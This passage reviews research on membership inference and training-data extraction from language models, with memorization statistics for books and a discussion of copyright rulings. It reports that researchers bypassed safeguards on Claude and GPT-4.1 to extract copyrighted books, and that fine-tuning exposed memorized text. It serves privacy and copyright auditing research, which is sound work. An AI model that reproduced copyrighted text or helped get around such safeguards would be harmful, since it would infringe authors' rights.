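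The right explanation for Pythia's email addresses and phone numbers depends on whether the model memorized them. A phone number needs a probability of about 2% per sample to have an even chance of appearing in 32 samples. If it is a random ten-digit number with no clues in the opening, training has raised its probability by a factor of about 200 million. A test with a good reference model should detect that easily, so an overall AUC near chance would mean that the average included many documents with no such signal. If the model guessed an address from a name, the probability may have been high before training on the document, as with the famous passage, and even a perfect list of individual membership scores might not show a leak.

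Maricato's two results also come from different documents. The weak membership scores are for MIMIR texts, while the leaks are from documents he chose because they contained an address or number. His only reference model, used in a comparison with older attacks, was a smaller Pythia model also trained on the Pile. The results don't show that a strong membership test would have failed on the 83 documents.

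### Why the theorem still holds

The theory section showed that an attacker who knows the candidates can turn an accurate reconstruction attack into a membership test. The famous passage might look like a counterexample, because the attacker can extract it 60% of the time but learns almost nothing about membership.

In the two-candidate game, however, the attack also has to work when the developer used the other candidate. Suppose z₀ is the famous passage and z₁ is some other text. If the developer trained on z₁, the model still outputs z₀ half the time, so it can output z₁ at most half the time. The attack's average success rate γ is therefore at most

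(0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55,

and the theorem guarantees a membership advantage of 2γ − 1 = 0.1. An attacker who answers z₀ whenever the model outputs the famous passage has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 50%, which is an advantage of exactly 0.1. The theorem is correct, but an attack that often outputs the same text whichever candidate the developer used can guarantee only a small advantage.

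Weak averages don't contradict the theorem either, because it says that a successful reconstruction attack provides a membership test, not that every published test will find the same records. Maricato's experiment on MIMIR illustrates this because it included non-members. On GitHub code, at least one of Pythia's samples recovered half or more of the real continuation for 67% of members and 11% of non-members. Treating such a recovery as a sign of membership would therefore give an advantage of 0.56, provided the two groups were otherwise comparable. On Wikipedia articles, general web pages and scientific papers, the model recovered almost the same amount from members and non-members, so a test based on recovery would be of little use.

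## Evidence from models whose training data are undisclosed

The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia published their training data, so auditors can check whether a text was in it. Most commercial developers don't publish theirs. An author who suspects that a company trained on her book has only the finished model to examine, and she has to convince a judge or another third party.

### Why a membership score isn't proof

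Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference can't provide convincing evidence when the training data are undisclosed. Suppose a writer shows that a model has an unusually low loss on her book. This is good evidence only if a model that hadn't trained on the book would rarely have such a low loss. To measure that false-positive rate, she would have to train the same model many times without the book. She doesn't have the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and she couldn't afford the computation.

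Researchers usually estimate a test's false-positive rate on other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. Suppose that models not trained on a particular book have, by chance, a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, but always have a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly identify the book as training data half the time, but its estimated false-positive rate would be zero.

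The comparison texts must also resemble the book. Texts from after the model's training cutoff often differ from it, which is why blind baselines did so well on WikiMIA. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but this only works for material published around that date. The developer may also have collected that source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the "before" texts are members.

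Another proposal is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter. Publishing a book changes the rest of the web, and a comparison with drafts can't account for that change.

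In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. An accused developer could use these errors to discredit an auditor in court. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal similarly said in an October 2026 keynote that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training data, but not definitive proof.

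### Evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a random canary. For example, a news site could hide a random nine-digit number in each article and later rank that number by the model's loss among all the numbers the site could have chosen. If the site counts any rank up to k out of N possible numbers as a detection, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. With k = 1,000 and N = 1 billion, that is one in a million. This bound requires no retraining because the site chose the number at random and nobody else had a reason to repeat it.

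The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words that a model learns from the text. Tests can detect it even if watermarked text makes up only 5% of the training data. But canaries and watermarks help only owners who added them before publishing.

The third is verbatim extraction, which works for texts that are already public. Suppose the attacker tries P prompts, and a model that never trained on the passage would have U plausible continuations, all about equally likely. The chance that such a model outputs the passage is then at most roughly

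P / U.

If each token in a 50-token passage has two equally plausible options, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible continuations. The probability that any of 1,000 prompts produces the exact passage by chance is therefore about one in a trillion. Extraction may fail on nearly every passage the author tries, but a single success can be better proof of membership than any loss score.

The weak point is the assumption that the continuations are equally likely. Nobody can count the plausible ways to continue a sentence, and some text has only one plausible continuation. For example, almost any model will output "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4".

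### Predictable text and prompts that give the answer

A model might output a passage because the passage is predictable or because the prompt supplied it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested both explanations by running the same procedures on text from after the models' training cutoffs.

The clearest case of a prompt supplying the answer is an instruction to repeat a passage. A version of OLMo 2 repeated training passages and new ones at the same rate, so its success wasn't evidence that it had memorized the training passages. An earlier method searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model output that text. On Llama 2 13B, this worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.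 Such a search makes P in the formula above enormous, since there are about 10^45 possible ten-token prompts, so the limit of P/U no longer rules anything out.

To measure predictability, the researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the cutoff. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model 50 tokens of each and checked whether its most likely continuation matched exactly:

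| Length of continuation | Match rate on training articles | False-positive rate estimated from later articles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, false positives could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. For 50-token continuations, the only match among the later articles was text that was already in the training data.

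Cooper and colleagues propose using such comparisons as a formal test. If c of N later passages score at least as high as the passage in question, the p-value is (1 + c)/(N + 1). With 5,000 later passages, the lowest possible value is 0.02%. But this test relies on the kind of comparison that Zhang and colleagues reject, and its p-values are reliable only to the extent that the two groups match. A small mismatch could matter a great deal for 10-token continuations, but experiments on books show why it matters much less for longer passages.

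### Measuring memorization in 200 books

In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers used for training. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and works by authors suing Meta. For each book and model, they followed the same procedure:

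1. They took 100 tokens from the start of the book and split them in half.
2. They computed the probability that the model, given the first half, would continue with exactly the second half.
3. They moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 of these overlapping windows.
4. They counted a second half as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.
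5. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one extracted passage.

Most models memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, with large differences between books. This table shows coverage at stricter probability thresholds for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta:

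| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

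All three models trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, although the researchers could extract only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages from it. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page book (similarity 0.992 out of 1), but the researchers had to insert the chapter headings where it stopped.

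#### Could the model have guessed the text?

The researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely of the remaining 62,000 or so passages had a probability of around 10^−16.

That is about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold, so even badly matched books would be an adequate comparison. Membership tests usually have to detect much smaller effects, such as the threefold increase in a passage's probability in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

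Longer prompts revealed more memorized text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage on Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of preceding text to nearly 80% with 800. Coverage of the 2025 novel stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice, so the extra context wasn't enough to make ordinary prose predictable.

#### Where the text came from

Extracting text from a model doesn't show where the developer got it. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model still reproduced parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These parts were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

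The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 have not said whether they used Books3. Cooper and colleagues conclude from the extracted passages that all three models trained on at least parts of some of the books. But the passages of *Beloved* extracted from both these models and the large Llama models are famous quotations that appear widely on the web. To show that a developer had the whole book, an author would need to extract many passages that appear nowhere else.

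#### Memorized but out of reach

A threshold of 0.1% misses passages that are far too likely to be chance but still too unlikely to extract. In their 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each book, using a later book by the same author. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing quotations from older works such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The highest probability among the remaining passages became the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21:

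| Book | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

Only one passage from a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed. A single comparison book can't establish a false-positive rate, and the highest-scoring passage in *Great Big Beautiful Life* was above all of these thresholds, though it was measured with longer prompts. The right-hand column is therefore safer evidence.

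With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to recover passages covering 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, less than a fifth of the text identified as memorized from token probabilities. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of success, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. For this book, detection identifies much more memorized text than an attacker could feasibly extract, but it needs token probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

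### Books from commercial models

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, so the researchers counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text likely to have been used in training. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and counted only near-verbatim stretches with at least 100 matching words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

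| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Even then, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of their overall risk.

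Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but that can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's continuation of the same novel used its characters and plot but contained no matching passage long enough to count as recovered text. A model trained only on summaries and reviews of the novel could write something similar.

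The researchers supplied only the short opening of the book, so thousands of words of matching text can't have come from the prompt. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs, and none of the four models could continue it. However, none could continue *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel in Books3. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a book wasn't in the training data.

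Fine-tuning can also expose text that a model doesn't normally output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. After fine-tuning the models only on books by Haruki Murakami, the researchers could extract text by more than 30 unrelated authors, including over 80% of one book and single stretches of more than 460 words. The models must have memorized this text before the fine-tuning.

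### What courts and legal scholars make of extraction

A copyright case can depend on whether the developer used a book for training, whether the model outputs it, or whether the model contains a copy. Extraction can provide evidence about all three, while membership inference provides evidence only about training, which developers sometimes admit.

In 2025, US judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, both judges noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

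Two European courts have considered whether a model is itself a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs. The ruling is under appeal. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, on different evidence. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that US courts haven't decided the question.

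If a model contains a copy of a book, making or downloading the model could infringe copyright even if nobody asks it for the book, unless fair use applies. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. On this view, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter*. Books that take hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract are harder to classify, because most outputs aren't copies. Lemley and Cooper find this approach unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely outcome under current law. Both worked on the 2025 book study, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

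*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that reconstruction attacks don't necessarily show that a copy exists in the model. As Lemley and Cooper describe the argument, extraction depends too heavily on the prompt and on prior knowledge. Lemley and Cooper reply that the prompt affects whether memorized text comes out, but doesn't put the text into the model. Their reply is convincing when a few opening words lead to a whole book, but it doesn't settle whether the law should treat a passage as a copy if it appears once in thousands of attempts.

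These differences between books also make group lawsuits difficult. Authors who sue together must usually show that their claims share legal and factual issues, and Cooper and colleagues found that memorization varied even between books by the same author. Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but Lemley and Cooper couldn't extract it from Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that, as far as current methods can detect, the model contains no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense.
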